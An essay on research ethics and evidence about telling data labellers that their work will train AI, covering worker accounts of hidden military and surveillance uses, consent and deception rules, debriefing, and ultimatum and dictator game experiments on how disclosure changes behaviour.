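One objection is that people often do jobs without knowing where the product will end up. A woman who makes screws rarely learns whether they go into prams or missiles, and few would say that her employer has violated her autonomy. But she usually knows who employs her and can ask a colleague where the screws go, while a rater on a platform may see only a project's nickname. A preference label is also more personal than a screw, because the system trained on it learns from the rater's own judgement. This difference is smaller for tasks such as marking words as nouns, which involve little personal judgement.

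### What data workers knew about their work

McKee assumes that some people would object. Data workers' own accounts show that some do, and what they object to.

The 2025 survey of US data workers by Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, an advocacy group, has the largest sample among these accounts, with 160 respondents. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks between April and July. Unhappy workers probably had more reason to answer. Besides the fears about jobs, 54% of respondents were concerned about surveillance and 47% about the use of AI to suppress free speech. One interviewee said, "I've labeled satellite images, and what are those used for?" Another, who worked for Outlier, regretted that the work would "apply to warfare, the police state". Others knew what they were building,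 including an analyst at the supplier Mercor who was training a model to do a recruiter's job.

The published results, which Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced on 30 September, include no figure for how many workers knew the purpose or client of their tasks, so they are better evidence that workers care about the purpose than of how often companies hide it. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Those forms cover what a worker will see, and a supplier could easily add a sentence about what the work is for.

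Journalists have documented more serious cases. In *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026; on the Pulitzer Center's site), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports on the Australian supplier Appen, drawing on contracts, interviews with nine former managers and conversations with workers. Appen received $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020. Two of the contracts mentioned Somali, including one for a database of telephone conversations and transcripts used to build speech recognition. All nine managers said Appen closely guarded the details of its military projects.

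One of the workers, whom the reporters call Ismail, left Somalia as a child and transcribed Somali recordings for Appen from a refugee camp in Kenya between 2015 and 2018. He and his friends often asked each other what the work was about. The recordings gave them little idea, because one might be of someone in a market and the next of someone worrying about security in the city. Even the project manager's name was hidden. A former manager of Somali teams said that he once felt "like I was part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers. The reporters couldn't establish whether Ismail's own tasks went to a military client, and Appen didn't respond to the reporters.

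Level 4 would not have helped Ismail much. "We will use your transcripts to train speech recognition for Somali" would have been true, but he still wouldn't have known the customer might be the US Air Force. Someone who objects to military use needs to know who the client is, or at least what kind of client.

Sometimes the type of system alone is enough to raise the objection. According to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, workers in East Africa and South Asia used the platform Toloka to draw rectangles around people in security-camera footage, and their work went into facial recognition used to suppress dissent in Russia. The Continent, an African newspaper, later spoke to five past and present Toloka freelancers, who confirmed that they hadn't known what their work was for. Some were shocked to find out.

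*Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes job listings found during a year of mapping data work platforms. One offered Egyptians $50 to make videos that imitated security-camera footage. Another offered people in several countries money to film their own identity documents, with Americans getting $25 and Indians $7. Neither listing named a client or explained where the material would go.

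All these reporters were looking for secrecy, so their cases can't show how common it is. But they do show that a task may not reveal an objectionable use, so raters can't be expected to work it out for themselves.

### Four reasons for saying less

Companies have real secrets to protect, and competitors can read a notice too, since anyone can sign up to a platform. But Dias found that workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. If raters have promised not to talk, the company can tell them more with less risk, so the need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for telling them nothing.

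A company with thousands of raters might object that some of them will always leak what they are told. That is a fair reason to withhold a product's name or launch date, and sometimes the client's name, but a poor reason to withhold the kind of system, because "a chatbot that answers general questions" is no use to a competitor. The company can also describe the client without naming it, for example by promising that it isn't a military, police or intelligence body. If the client is one of these and the company can't say so, it could recruit only people who have agreed to work for undisclosed government clients.

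Non-disclosure agreements have drawbacks of their own. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence*, from Tech Policy Press, describes agreements that bar workers from discussing their jobs even with therapists or family. McKee worries that people who have signed a confidentiality agreement may not report risks, even when the agreement allows it, because they fear legal trouble or losing their pay. If a team tells raters more in exchange for secrecy, it should list the few facts they must keep secret and leave them free to discuss everything else.

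Another worry is that knowing the purpose will distort people's judgements, and experiments with the ultimatum game suggest that it can. This is the best scientific argument for saying less, and a team may have good reason to delay part of the explanation if disclosure changes the answers. But if disclosure makes people leave, keeping quiet would mean collecting labels from people who object and would have refused. The details most likely to bias a comparison, such as which answer came from the new chatbot, are often ones that nobody would refuse over.

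Another concern is that people won't read a long notice. HHS's advisory committee on research protections suggested that added length and irrelevant content could make consent less effective. Its example was a stock sentence telling people that their only alternative is not to take part, which they probably already know. The level 4 sentence in the table is only nineteen words long. If a notice is too long, the team can cut something raters care about less.

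Nobody can foresee every use of the data, especially in a published dataset, and this is the hardest argument to answer. Still, a team may know more than it admits. If it followed the advice of Smith and colleagues and wrote down harmful uses at the start, it can draw on that list. When Ismail began transcribing in 2015, Appen had held military contracts for about ten years. It could have told him that its customers included armed forces, even if it didn't yet know who would buy his transcripts.

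The Common Rule's *broad consent*, which covers storing identifiable information and reusing it in later research, is a useful model for uses that really are unknown. Under section 46.116(d), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), investigators must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the research that follows. They must also describe the kinds of institutions or researchers that might do it and how long they may keep the data, which can be indefinitely. Unless they plan to give people details of each study, they must warn them that they won't be told the details of specific studies and might have refused some of them. Broad consent applies only to research, but a company could use similar wording for later commercial uses.

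### Incomplete disclosure and deception

Researchers can sometimes legitimately withhold part of a study's purpose. Colorado College's *Deception* describes a continuum from *incomplete disclosure*, in which participants aren't told all of the study's goals but aren't misled, to active deception, in which researchers deliberately mislead them.

Not telling raters which chatbot is new is incomplete disclosure, but a company that wants to train a chatbot deceives raters if it tells them they are helping a university understand how students learn. Telling raters "We will use your choices for research" when the task's main purpose is to train a commercial product is uncomfortably close to deception, because most people would assume this was the full explanation.

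When a study needs full consent under the Common Rule, the form must normally explain the purposes of the research. Section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations lets an IRB approve a form that omits or alters this and other standard elements, if it finds that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the change;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the study without it in that form;
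- the change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare; and
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The board can't remove or alter the general requirements in paragraph (a) of the section. One of them is to give people the information that a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to take part. So the board can let a team leave out part of the purpose only if a reasonable person wouldn't want to know that part when deciding.

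The board can also waive consent altogether, including paragraph (a), if it makes the same five findings. In theory, a team that isn't allowed to leave out one important fact could ask to leave out all of them. A board should be reluctant to grant this waiver for a labelling task. The raters are already reading instructions on a screen, so the researchers can easily ask for their consent, and hiding a use they might object to arguably affects their rights.

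Exempt research has looser conditions. Section 46.104(d)(3) in eCFR requires participants to agree in advance to any deception, but only for benign behavioural interventions. The survey exemption, which could cover many labelling tasks, states no such condition. Universities can add their own. Brown University accepts deception or incomplete disclosure in exempt studies if researchers obtain this advance agreement by telling participants that some parts of the study won't be explained until the end.

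Two examples in the advisory committee's guidance, published by HHS (2017), show the limits of the behavioural exemption. In one, restaurant customers agree to take a survey after their meal, knowing that the researchers will withhold some details until afterwards. They don't know that the study is about tipping or that the researchers have randomly assigned them to see a suggested service charge or none. The committee considers this study exempt. In the other, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team posing as a possible date rejects them. These students also agreed to have information withheld, but the study isn't exempt because many of them would probably feel humiliated.

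Training an AI on someone's choices is painless, like the tipping study, but a rater might object to its purpose. Hardly anyone refuses on principle to help with research on service charges. But a rater who agrees to "we will explain part of the purpose later" can't know whether the missing part is the one she would refuse. The federal exemption doesn't address this directly, but some universities do. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate, and to explain why a method without deception wouldn't work. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* has a similar rule for significant aspects of a study.

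Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code, which Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* reproduce, allows deception only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving participants about research that researchers would reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, though labelling rarely causes either. The code binds psychologists, not AI companies. The APA was still revising it in August 2026, when the programme for the *Ethics Committee Presents* sessions at its convention included a discussion of the current draft.

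### What debriefing has to offer

*Debriefing* means explaining after the task what the researchers withheld or misstated before it. Under standard 8.07, psychologists must explain any deception as early as they can, preferably when each participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data. Standard 8.08 requires them to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the nature and results of the research, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions that the psychologists know about.

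If the team withholds the purpose at first, it should later tell raters what it will use their labels for and why it didn't say so earlier. Raters need a simple way to remove their labels, and they should keep their pay if they do. McKee recommends that consent forms explain when researchers will no longer be able to identify and withdraw a particular person's data. The team therefore has to keep the link between labels and worker codes until the removal deadline passes.

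The code's final deadline for debriefing, the end of data collection, can be too late for AI work. A company that collects labels for six months may train a model on the first month's labels while still collecting the rest. It could then debrief everyone on the last day, as the code permits, when the early raters can no longer keep their labels out of that training. If a team has concealed a training use, it should not train on a rater's labels until that rater has had a real chance to remove them.

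Debriefing can repair more here than in some psychology experiments. Researchers can't undo the rejection in the dating study, but a team can delete a rater's labels before using them, so that she hasn't contributed to the system. She has still spent time on work she might have refused. She is also probably tired and about to leave the page when the team asks whether she minds, so few withdrawals would be weak evidence that few raters objected.

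### Would a reasonable person want to know?

The Common Rule's general requirement is to give people the information a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to take part. Information can meet this test even if it wouldn't change the decision. Someone buying a house wants to know about the neighbours even if she'll probably buy it anyway.

By that test, raters should usually know beforehand that their data will train an AI. The workers' accounts contain several reasons for wanting to know, including the fear of replacing colleagues and objections to surveillance, and none seems unreasonable. HHS also tells researchers to disclose all critical information about a study.

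It is less clear how many people would refuse. Some respondents told the Communications Workers of America that they were training their own replacements, and they were evidently doing the work anyway. But 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, so their staying is weak evidence that they approved. People can also use the information without refusing, for instance by asking for more money or choosing a different project.

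How much to reveal also depends on the setting. Raters on a platform that recruits people for AI tasks already expect the work to involve AI, so it is more useful to tell them what kind of system it is and whether their labels will train it. A student who answers an advert for "a study of clear explanations" does not expect AI to be involved. Raters also have more at stake when they supply an hour of speech to a company that makes artificial voices than when they mark nouns.

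An IRB can't use its power to alter consent to approve a form that leaves out a fact a reasonable person would want to know. Arizona's and Maine's rules also forbid deceiving people about such a fact if it would affect their willingness to take part, even if researchers plan to debrief them afterwards. Researchers can still withhold their hypothesis, the source of each answer and other details that matter to the result but not to the decision to take part.

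Measuring the effect of disclosure is difficult because the experiment needs a group that doesn't know about the AI training. The simplest solution is not to train on that group's labels. The researchers then hide the question they are studying, but not a use of those people's labels. They can explain the experiment afterwards and ask for permission if they want to train on the labels after all.

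### The level for the invented laboratory

The laboratory should choose level 5 for all 230 raters. It has no outside client whose secrets it must keep, and it has to identify itself to the EU workers anyway. It already hopes to publish the labels and train its next chatbot on them, so both uses are foreseeable. The 10 staff members probably know all this from their jobs, and it would be hard to justify telling the 200 online workers less just because they are further away.

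The laboratory should also tell raters that it may compare how students and online workers choose, since that part of the project is about them. It doesn't have to reveal which group it expects to prefer which answers. It can tell raters at the start that they won't learn which version of the chatbot wrote each answer until the end. It can then reveal the versions in a short debriefing and give the deadline for removing labels, which should come before both training and publication.

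A laboratory that publishes its dataset can choose a licence that forbids military use or surveillance, and tell raters about it. It shouldn't promise them that nobody will use the data that way, because it can't check what everyone who downloads it does.

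## Experiments in which people knew they were training an AI

A team that postpones part of its explanation for scientific reasons assumes that the explanation would change people's answers. Researchers have tested that assumption by paying people to make choices and telling some of them that an AI would learn from their choices. A *disclosure effect* is a change in raters' behaviour caused by telling them how a team will use their data. Most of the evidence for disclosure effects comes from Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis, who have used the ultimatum game.

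### Dividing $10

In an ultimatum game, the proposer might offer to keep $8 out of $10 and give the responder $2. If the responder rejects the offer, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent theory is that low offers make them angry enough to give up a little money to punish the proposer.

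When an AI learns how to make offers from people's responses, people can also teach it by rejecting an offer. In an example with invented percentages, an AI built to keep as much money as possible can offer a responder either $3 or $5 out of $10. If 75% of responders accept $3 and 98% accept $5, the low offer earns the AI $7 × 0.75 = $5.25 on average and the fair offer earns it $4.90, so it learns to offer $3. If responders know about the training and only 60% of them accept $3, the low offer earns $4.20 and the AI learns to offer $5. A modest change in people's behaviour can therefore reverse what an AI learns from it.

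### Rejecting money to teach an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reported two preregistered experiments with people from Prolific. In Experiment 1, 110 people trained an AI and 103 served as controls. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI as the proposer and 12 with another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. Everyone knew there would be a chance to return for another session within a few weeks.

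The researchers told the training group that an AI would learn from their choices and that they would meet this AI in the later session. They didn't explain how it would learn. Each round began with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI", and a webcam icon stayed in the corner of the screen while the participant looked at the offer. The control group saw none of this, and their choices didn't train an AI.

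Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. Everyone earned $8.50 an hour, plus a bonus of 5% of what they won in one round drawn at random. A person who rejected a $3 offer lost 15 cents only if the computer drew that round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up about five cents on average.

The training group rejected more unfair offers than the controls and accepted fair offers at about the same rate. The overall difference in acceptance was borderline, significant at the 5% level in one analysis (p = 0.04) but not in another (p = 0.064). The evidence was clearer that the effect of training depended on whether an offer was fair (F = 8.97, p = 0.003).

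This could simply have been a way to earn more later. The bonus rate was due to rise to 15% in the later session, so teaching the AI to offer $5 instead of $2 could be worth 45 cents. Experiment 2 therefore had two kinds of trainer. The researchers told 127 people that they would meet the AI themselves, and told 107 others that only other participants would. Another 101 people served as controls.

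In the table, *t* is the difference between two groups' average acceptance rates divided by its standard error, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: trainers who would meet the AI, against controls | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 2.62, p = 0.01) | No clear difference (t = −0.55, p = 0.58) |
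| Experiment 2: trainers who would meet the AI, against controls | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 4.67, p < 0.001) | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 3.55, p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 2: trainers whose AI only others would meet, against controls | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 4.99, p < 0.001) | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 2.08, p = 0.04) |
| Experiment 2: the two kinds of trainer against each other | No clear difference (t = −0.39, p = 0.69) | No clear difference (t = 1.34, p = 0.18) |

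People who were told that only strangers would meet the AI gave up money to train it about as readily as people who expected to meet it themselves. The drop in acceptance of fair offers in Experiment 2 came mostly from offers of $4, which the researchers counted as fair but which still leave the proposer with more. Some trainers may have wanted something closer to an even split.

A rough estimate from the statistics is that trainers and controls differed by about 0.36 standard deviations on unfair offers in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, the difference was about 0.62 for trainers who would meet the AI and 0.69 for those who wouldn't. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainer would accept fewer unfair offers than a randomly chosen control about 60% of the time in Experiment 1 and about two-thirds of the time in Experiment 2. The effect is noticeable, but the groups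 overlap a great deal. The condition in which people expected to meet the AI was the same in both experiments, and with samples of this size, chance could explain why its effect looked larger in Experiment 2.

Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no clear difference. Several earlier studies had found that people tolerate more unfairness from computers than from people. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants cared less about who the partner was because they played online and saw only a plain silhouette.

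### A change that outlasted the training

The same team, Treiman, Ho and Kool, then reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people who knew they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it fairness, whether or not they could benefit directly. Two of the set-ups also appear in the team's 2023 paper, so the two papers may describe fewer than seven separate experiments.

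In one new experiment, the team removed the webcam icon from the training group's screens because a picture of a camera could make people feel watched, and people who feel watched may behave better whatever they believe about AI. Participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

Participants returned two or three days later to play again, and Treiman and colleagues told them that no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI in the first session, which lasted about five minutes, still played as they had before. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become habitual.

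"Habit" may be too strong a word for behaviour that people picked up in five minutes. A person who turned down $2 on Monday might turn it down again on Wednesday to be consistent, or because the first session led her to decide what was fair, rather than automatically. For a team collecting data, the persistence matters more than its cause. Experienced workers may bring their behaviour from earlier AI tasks into a new one, even if they haven't been told what it is for. An experiment that compared informed and uninformed workers could then underestimate the effect of disclosure, because some of the uninformed workers would already be behaving as if they were training an AI.

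### When accepting a low offer pays twice

People who train an AI to make offers have a selfish reason to demand fairness if they will later face it themselves. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, removed that reason by having some participants in three experiments train an AI to respond to offers instead. In a later session, the AI would answer proposals from the participants themselves or from other people.

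A participant who will later make proposals to the AI she has trained does better in both sessions by accepting a low offer. If she accepts $2 today, she gains $2 and teaches the AI to accept $2, so next time she can keep $8. If she rejects it, she gets nothing today, and the AI may later reject her own low offers, so she might have to give up $5 to reach a deal. The researchers reasoned that people who thought this through to maximise their earnings would accept, while people who followed their intuitions about fairness would reject.

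Participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than deliberation, and warn that people often build their biases into the AI as a result.

The design cleverly separates fairness from profit, and the result makes it hard to explain the 2023 findings as mere investment. The result is weaker evidence about how hard people were thinking. Someone could reflect carefully, understand that accepting would pay better, and still reject the $2 because she doesn't want to help build an AI that accepts bad deals. Others may have rejected it without working out the consequences, which requires thinking ahead to a session in which the roles are reversed. Only the second group would be acting on intuition in the sense the researchers mean.

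Kool has also been cautious about the earlier experiments, telling WashU that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" and that the set-up might only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The team hadn't asked participants about their motives.

### Dictators who trained an algorithm

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), a study from Germany and France, seems at first to contradict these results. It used *dictator games*, in which one player chooses how to divide money and the other has no say. A dictator can't punish anyone by rejecting an offer, and can be fair only by giving up money.

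The researchers recruited 322 students from Goethe University Frankfurt in July and August 2020 and put them in 161 pairs, with one member of each pair acting as the dictator. Both members first completed five tedious tasks so that they would feel they had earned the money. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points, with 100 points worth one euro. In an invented example, she might choose either 800 points for herself and 300 for her partner or 600 for herself and 500 for her partner. The researchers defined the selfish option as the one that paid the dictator at least as much as the other option.

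Next, a machine-learning program used the 30 choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st game, and the researchers paid both players according to its prediction. They also paid for one of the first 30 games, drawn at random, so the program's one decision counted as much toward the players' pay as the dictator's 30 choices combined. The researchers ran five versions of the experiment, which differed in who else the program would affect.

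| Version | What the trained program affected | Selfish choices, all 30 games | Selfish choices in games where the players' interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The present pair's payments | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Externality | Also a later pair of strangers | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| Offspring | Also a later pair, with each present player receiving half of what the later player in the same role got from the program | 73.0% | 73.0% |
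| Offspring Switch | As in Offspring, but with a 50% chance that the present players' extra payments were swapped | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| Switch | The present pair only, with a 50% chance that their payments from the program were swapped | 63.9% | 58.2% |

Dictators were not more generous when they learned that the program would also make decisions for strangers. A share in the later pair's earnings did not make them more generous either, if they were sure to receive the later dictator's share (the Offspring treatment). They made more equal choices when they might receive the later receiver's share instead (Offspring Switch), and so could lose from what they had taught the program. Selfish choices fell from 73.0% in Offspring to 58.7% in Offspring Switch (p < 0.001).

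Part of this is self-interest, since a dictator who may end up with the receiver's payment has a reason to care how large it is. Klockmann and colleagues allowed for this with a simple model of how much weight dictators gave to the other player. If $\pi_D$ is the dictator's payment and $\pi_R$ the receiver's, her satisfaction is

$$u = (1-w)\,\pi_D + w\,\pi_R.$$

A weight $w$ of 0 means the dictator ignores her partner's money, and a weight of 0.5 means she counts both payments equally. The researchers estimated one weight for games in which she had less than her partner and another for games in which she had more. When she had less, the weight rose from −0.04 in Offspring to 0.25 in Offspring Switch. When she had more, it rose from 0.34 to 0.51. The changed incentives alone would have given a purely selfish dictator a weight of only 0.1. Such a dictator would also have chosen the selfish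 option in 80% of the games, far more often than the real dictators did.

The researchers compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will hold in it. They conclude that training an algorithm made people feel responsible for later players only when the people training it could be harmed themselves.

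The "only" is less certain than the rest. Each version had between 30 and 34 dictators, and the reported standard errors make the comparison between Baseline and Externality compatible with anything from about 7 percentage points fewer selfish choices to about 9 points more. The study therefore provides no evidence that people acted differently for the sake of strangers, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. Weak evidence suggests that strangers did matter once the dictator's own position was uncertain. When interests conflicted, dictators were less selfish in Offspring Switch than in Switch, where no later pair was involved (48.4% against 58.2%, p = 0.039). After correction for the number of comparisons, that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

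All these dictators, including those in Baseline, knew from the start that they were training an algorithm. The study compares different consequences of training, so it can't contradict the main finding from St. Louis, which came from comparing people who knew about the training with people who didn't.

The closest comparison in the 2023 experiments is between people training an AI for themselves and people training one for others, since both groups knew about the training. The two groups behaved alike. Together, the studies suggest that knowing an AI will learn from you may matter more than knowing who will encounter it, unless the details make you imagine being on the losing side. A responder in the ultimatum game already has a low offer in front of her, so she doesn't need to imagine it. This may be why a personal stake made no extra difference in St. Louis but a large difference in Frankfurt.

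The Frankfurt results also give some reason to doubt that fairness towards an AI's future partners is always the quick, intuitive response. Dictators in Offspring Switch, the more egalitarian group, took an average of 13.9 seconds over each choice, compared with 9.9 seconds in Offspring. However, this was an exploratory analysis of a different game, and a more complicated payment rule could by itself make people slower.

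### Why would people behave differently?

The most obvious rival explanation is *experimenter demand*, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly. The training group could easily have guessed, because they were reminded two dozen times that a machine was learning from them, and the game is plainly about fairness. Removing the webcam icon tested whether they changed their behavior because they felt watched, but not whether they wanted the researchers to see them as good teachers. The second session counts somewhat against this explanation, because people kept rejecting unfair offers after being told that their responses would not be used for training. But demand could have changed how they played in the first session, and they could then have kept playing that way out of habit.

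A related problem is that the 2023 controls heard nothing about how anyone would use their choices, while the training group learned both that their choices had a later use and that this use was to train an AI. If the researchers had told another group that future human players would study their choices, that group might have become stricter too. Without such a group, it is hard to say how much of the effect is specific to AI.

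This matters more for choosing a notice's wording than for predicting whether the notice as a whole will change the data. The controls knew they were in a study, and the trainers also knew that an AI would learn from their choices. The experiments therefore compare something like "We will use your choices for research" with "We will use your choices to train an AI". They don't show what happens when a team moves from "AI research" to naming the kind of system, or from there to naming the client, so they don't justify withholding those details from people who already know they are training an AI.

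The reminders were also far more prominent than an ordinary notice, which raters see once before starting and may click past. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), only people who read the information about training rejected more unfair offers. A single sentence at the top of a task may well have a smaller effect than those found in 2023.

Treiman and colleagues question whether their results would hold at higher stakes. In other studies, people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved, so someone who will give up 15 cents to improve an AI might not give up $15. This seriously limits what the experiments show about bargaining, but it matters much less for labelling, because a rater who picks the politer of two answers instead of the clearer one usually loses nothing. People who will give up a little money to influence an AI should be at least as willing to do it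 for free.

Participants also had to guess how the AI would learn. They might have imagined a program that copied their idea of fairness, or one that looked for the lowest offer they would accept. Rejecting a bad offer makes sense against both, but for different reasons. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would be more punitive if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings. However, in the experiments Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues report in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, players generally didn't distinguish between an algorithm that imitated people and one that maximised its gains, or between algorithms with and without an explanation. They were more willing to forgo money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. Those players were bargaining with algorithms rather than teaching them, so the question is still open. Klockmann and colleagues explained machine learning to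 their participants before the first choice, which is another reason to be careful in comparing their results with those from St. Louis.

The people who trained an AI for strangers may also have been fair because they hoped other trainers would be fair in return. They knew there would be another session and might have expected to meet an AI that someone else had trained. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by running the experiment with no later session, so that nobody could hope for a returned favour.

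The data changed whichever of these explanations is right. If people reject more offers because they want to please the researchers, the AI still learns from the rejections. Knowing the reason would help predict when the change will happen again, since a commercial labelling project has different reminders, incentives and relationships from a five-minute game.

### From bargaining to labelling

Bargaining games are useful because researchers can measure fairness in dollars. The desire to influence an AI can affect some labelling tasks more than others. A rater marking parts of speech has little reason to change her labels to improve future AI systems, though knowing the purpose might make her more careful or more bored. A rater deciding whether a comment is abusive applies a social norm, much as a responder in a bargaining game does when she decides that $2 is too little. If the rater knows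 her labels will train a moderation system, she may apply the norm she wants it to enforce, and be stricter or more lenient than she would be as an ordinary reader.

Preference labels probably fall somewhere in between. In the invented laboratory, a rater might find one chatbot answer clearer but choose the other because it expresses uncertainty and she would like chatbots to do that more often. Her label would be recorded as a judgement about clarity, although it reflected her view of how the chatbot should behave. This is the closest counterpart to rejecting a low offer for the sake of an AI's later partners. The games make such choices plausible, but they don't show how often they happen when there is no money to divide and nobody has treated the rater unfairly.

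Raters may also feel less influential than the players did. Klockmann and colleagues deliberately had their program learn from one dictator at a time, so that each could see that her choices mattered. In a project with 230 raters, let alone thousands, one person's labels rarely decide the outcome. Some raters may see no point in trying to teach the model, while others may try anyway, as people vote in elections that a single vote is unlikely to decide.

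Whether a disclosure effect makes the data worse depends on what the system is for, so a team has to know that before it can call the effect a bias. In Treiman's example, drivers who know they are training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and a car that learned only from them might cope badly in St. Louis, where people often run short yellow lights. "AI might need to learn to run yellows," she told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (republished by Government Technology). If a system has to predict what people do, labels from people who are behaving more carefully than usual will make its predictions less accurate. If it is supposed to act as people think it should, the same labels might be better than ones from people who weren't thinking about how it should act.

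Knowing that they are training an AI also won't necessarily make people behave better. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to be racist and antisemitic. Those users were anonymous volunteers embarrassing a company for fun, whereas paid raters risk losing their jobs. But the Twitter users also knew that an AI was learning from them, and it didn't make them fairer. A rater who believes that she is training her own replacement could also have a motive for giving bad answers, which someone splitting $10 with a stranger in a game doesn't have.

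People can respond to training by supplying less data as well as different data. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) study contributors to the image site Unsplash whose works became training data for commercial AI. They note that creators can limit access to existing works, change what they make or stop making anything. The ultimatum experiments measure only how people play, so they miss anyone who would rather not play.

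The evidence is also limited because the same three people wrote the ultimatum papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025 and *Opting In?*, according to the publication list of the university's CDM Lab. There seems to be no independent replication yet. Their central result has held up across several of their own variations, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but those variations share a game and many of the same design choices. A laboratory that wanted to know whether disclosure changes its labels would learn more from telling a random half of its raters about the training and comparing the two halves' labels than from any further study of the ultimatum game. It would have to calculate beforehand how many raters it needed, and ask the uninformed half before training on their labels.

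## How disclosure affects reading, participation and labelling

Showing every rater the same sentence about AI training may inform only some of them. In *Opting In?*, Treiman and colleagues tested what happens when people can skip the explanation.

### Agreeing, knowing and reading

A consent process could change training data in several ways. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. People may also behave differently once they know an AI will learn from them, even if they know nothing else about it, or they may do so only if they read the details. Treiman and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish these possibilities, again using the ultimatum game.

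The first experiment varied whether participants could opt into the training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it responded to offers much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

In the second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared a brief text with a detailed one. People spent a similar time on both, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. So a team has little reason to worry that a detailed notice will distort its data more than a brief one. But people who spend the same time on a longer text must be skimming more of it, so hardly anyone may read a fact near the end.

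Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about AI training alters the data only when people engage with it. However, reading may have made people stricter, or stricter people may have chosen to read. Someone who opens an optional page about how an AI will learn may already care more about fairness than someone who skips it, and might have rejected a $2 offer anyway.

Comparing non-readers with people who were never told about the training can help show whether reading the page makes people stricter or stricter people are more likely to read it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of people read the page and reject 70% of unfair offers, while everyone else rejects 50%, for an overall average of 54%. If reading causes the entire difference, a group never told about the training should reject 50%, the same as the non-readers. If reading causes none of it, that group should reject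 54%, because it has the same mix of strict and lenient people as the whole informed group. The non-readers in *Opting In?* behaved like the uninformed group, which fits the causal explanation better. This is weak evidence, though, because the two predictions differ by only four percentage points in this example, and an experiment could easily miss a gap that small.

A better test is to give a random half of the participants the option to read and compare the two halves as wholes, without separating readers from non-readers. If the option makes no difference to people who ignore it, then

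$$\text{effect of reading} = \frac{\text{rejection rate with the option} - \text{rejection rate without it}}{\text{share who read}}.$$

If 50% reject in the half without the option, the invented numbers give (54 − 50) ÷ 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the statistical uncertainty by five, so the test needs a large sample when few people read.

The earlier experiments seem to contradict this result, since their participants became stricter without opening an optional page. Those experiments had no such page. The researchers told participants about the training directly, and in 2023 reminded them in every round. In *Opting In?*, people who agreed without reading knew about the training in some sense, but probably weren't thinking about it when they were offered $2. The simplest explanation for both results is that disclosure changes people's choices only if they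 have the training in mind while they choose, and that reading about it and seeing constant reminders both achieve this. An experiment that varied the reading and the reminders separately could test this explanation.

If only raters who read the disclosure change their behaviour, the average shift in a dataset is roughly the share of raters who read it multiplied by the shift among them. A 20-point shift among 20% of raters moves the average by only four points. The dataset then mixes labels from raters who read the disclosure with labels from raters who didn't, and the row for each label doesn't show which group it came from.

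### How many people read, and what helps them understand?

People have good reasons not to read privacy policies. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading every policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days (cited in Wildemann and Ambach, 2026, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*).

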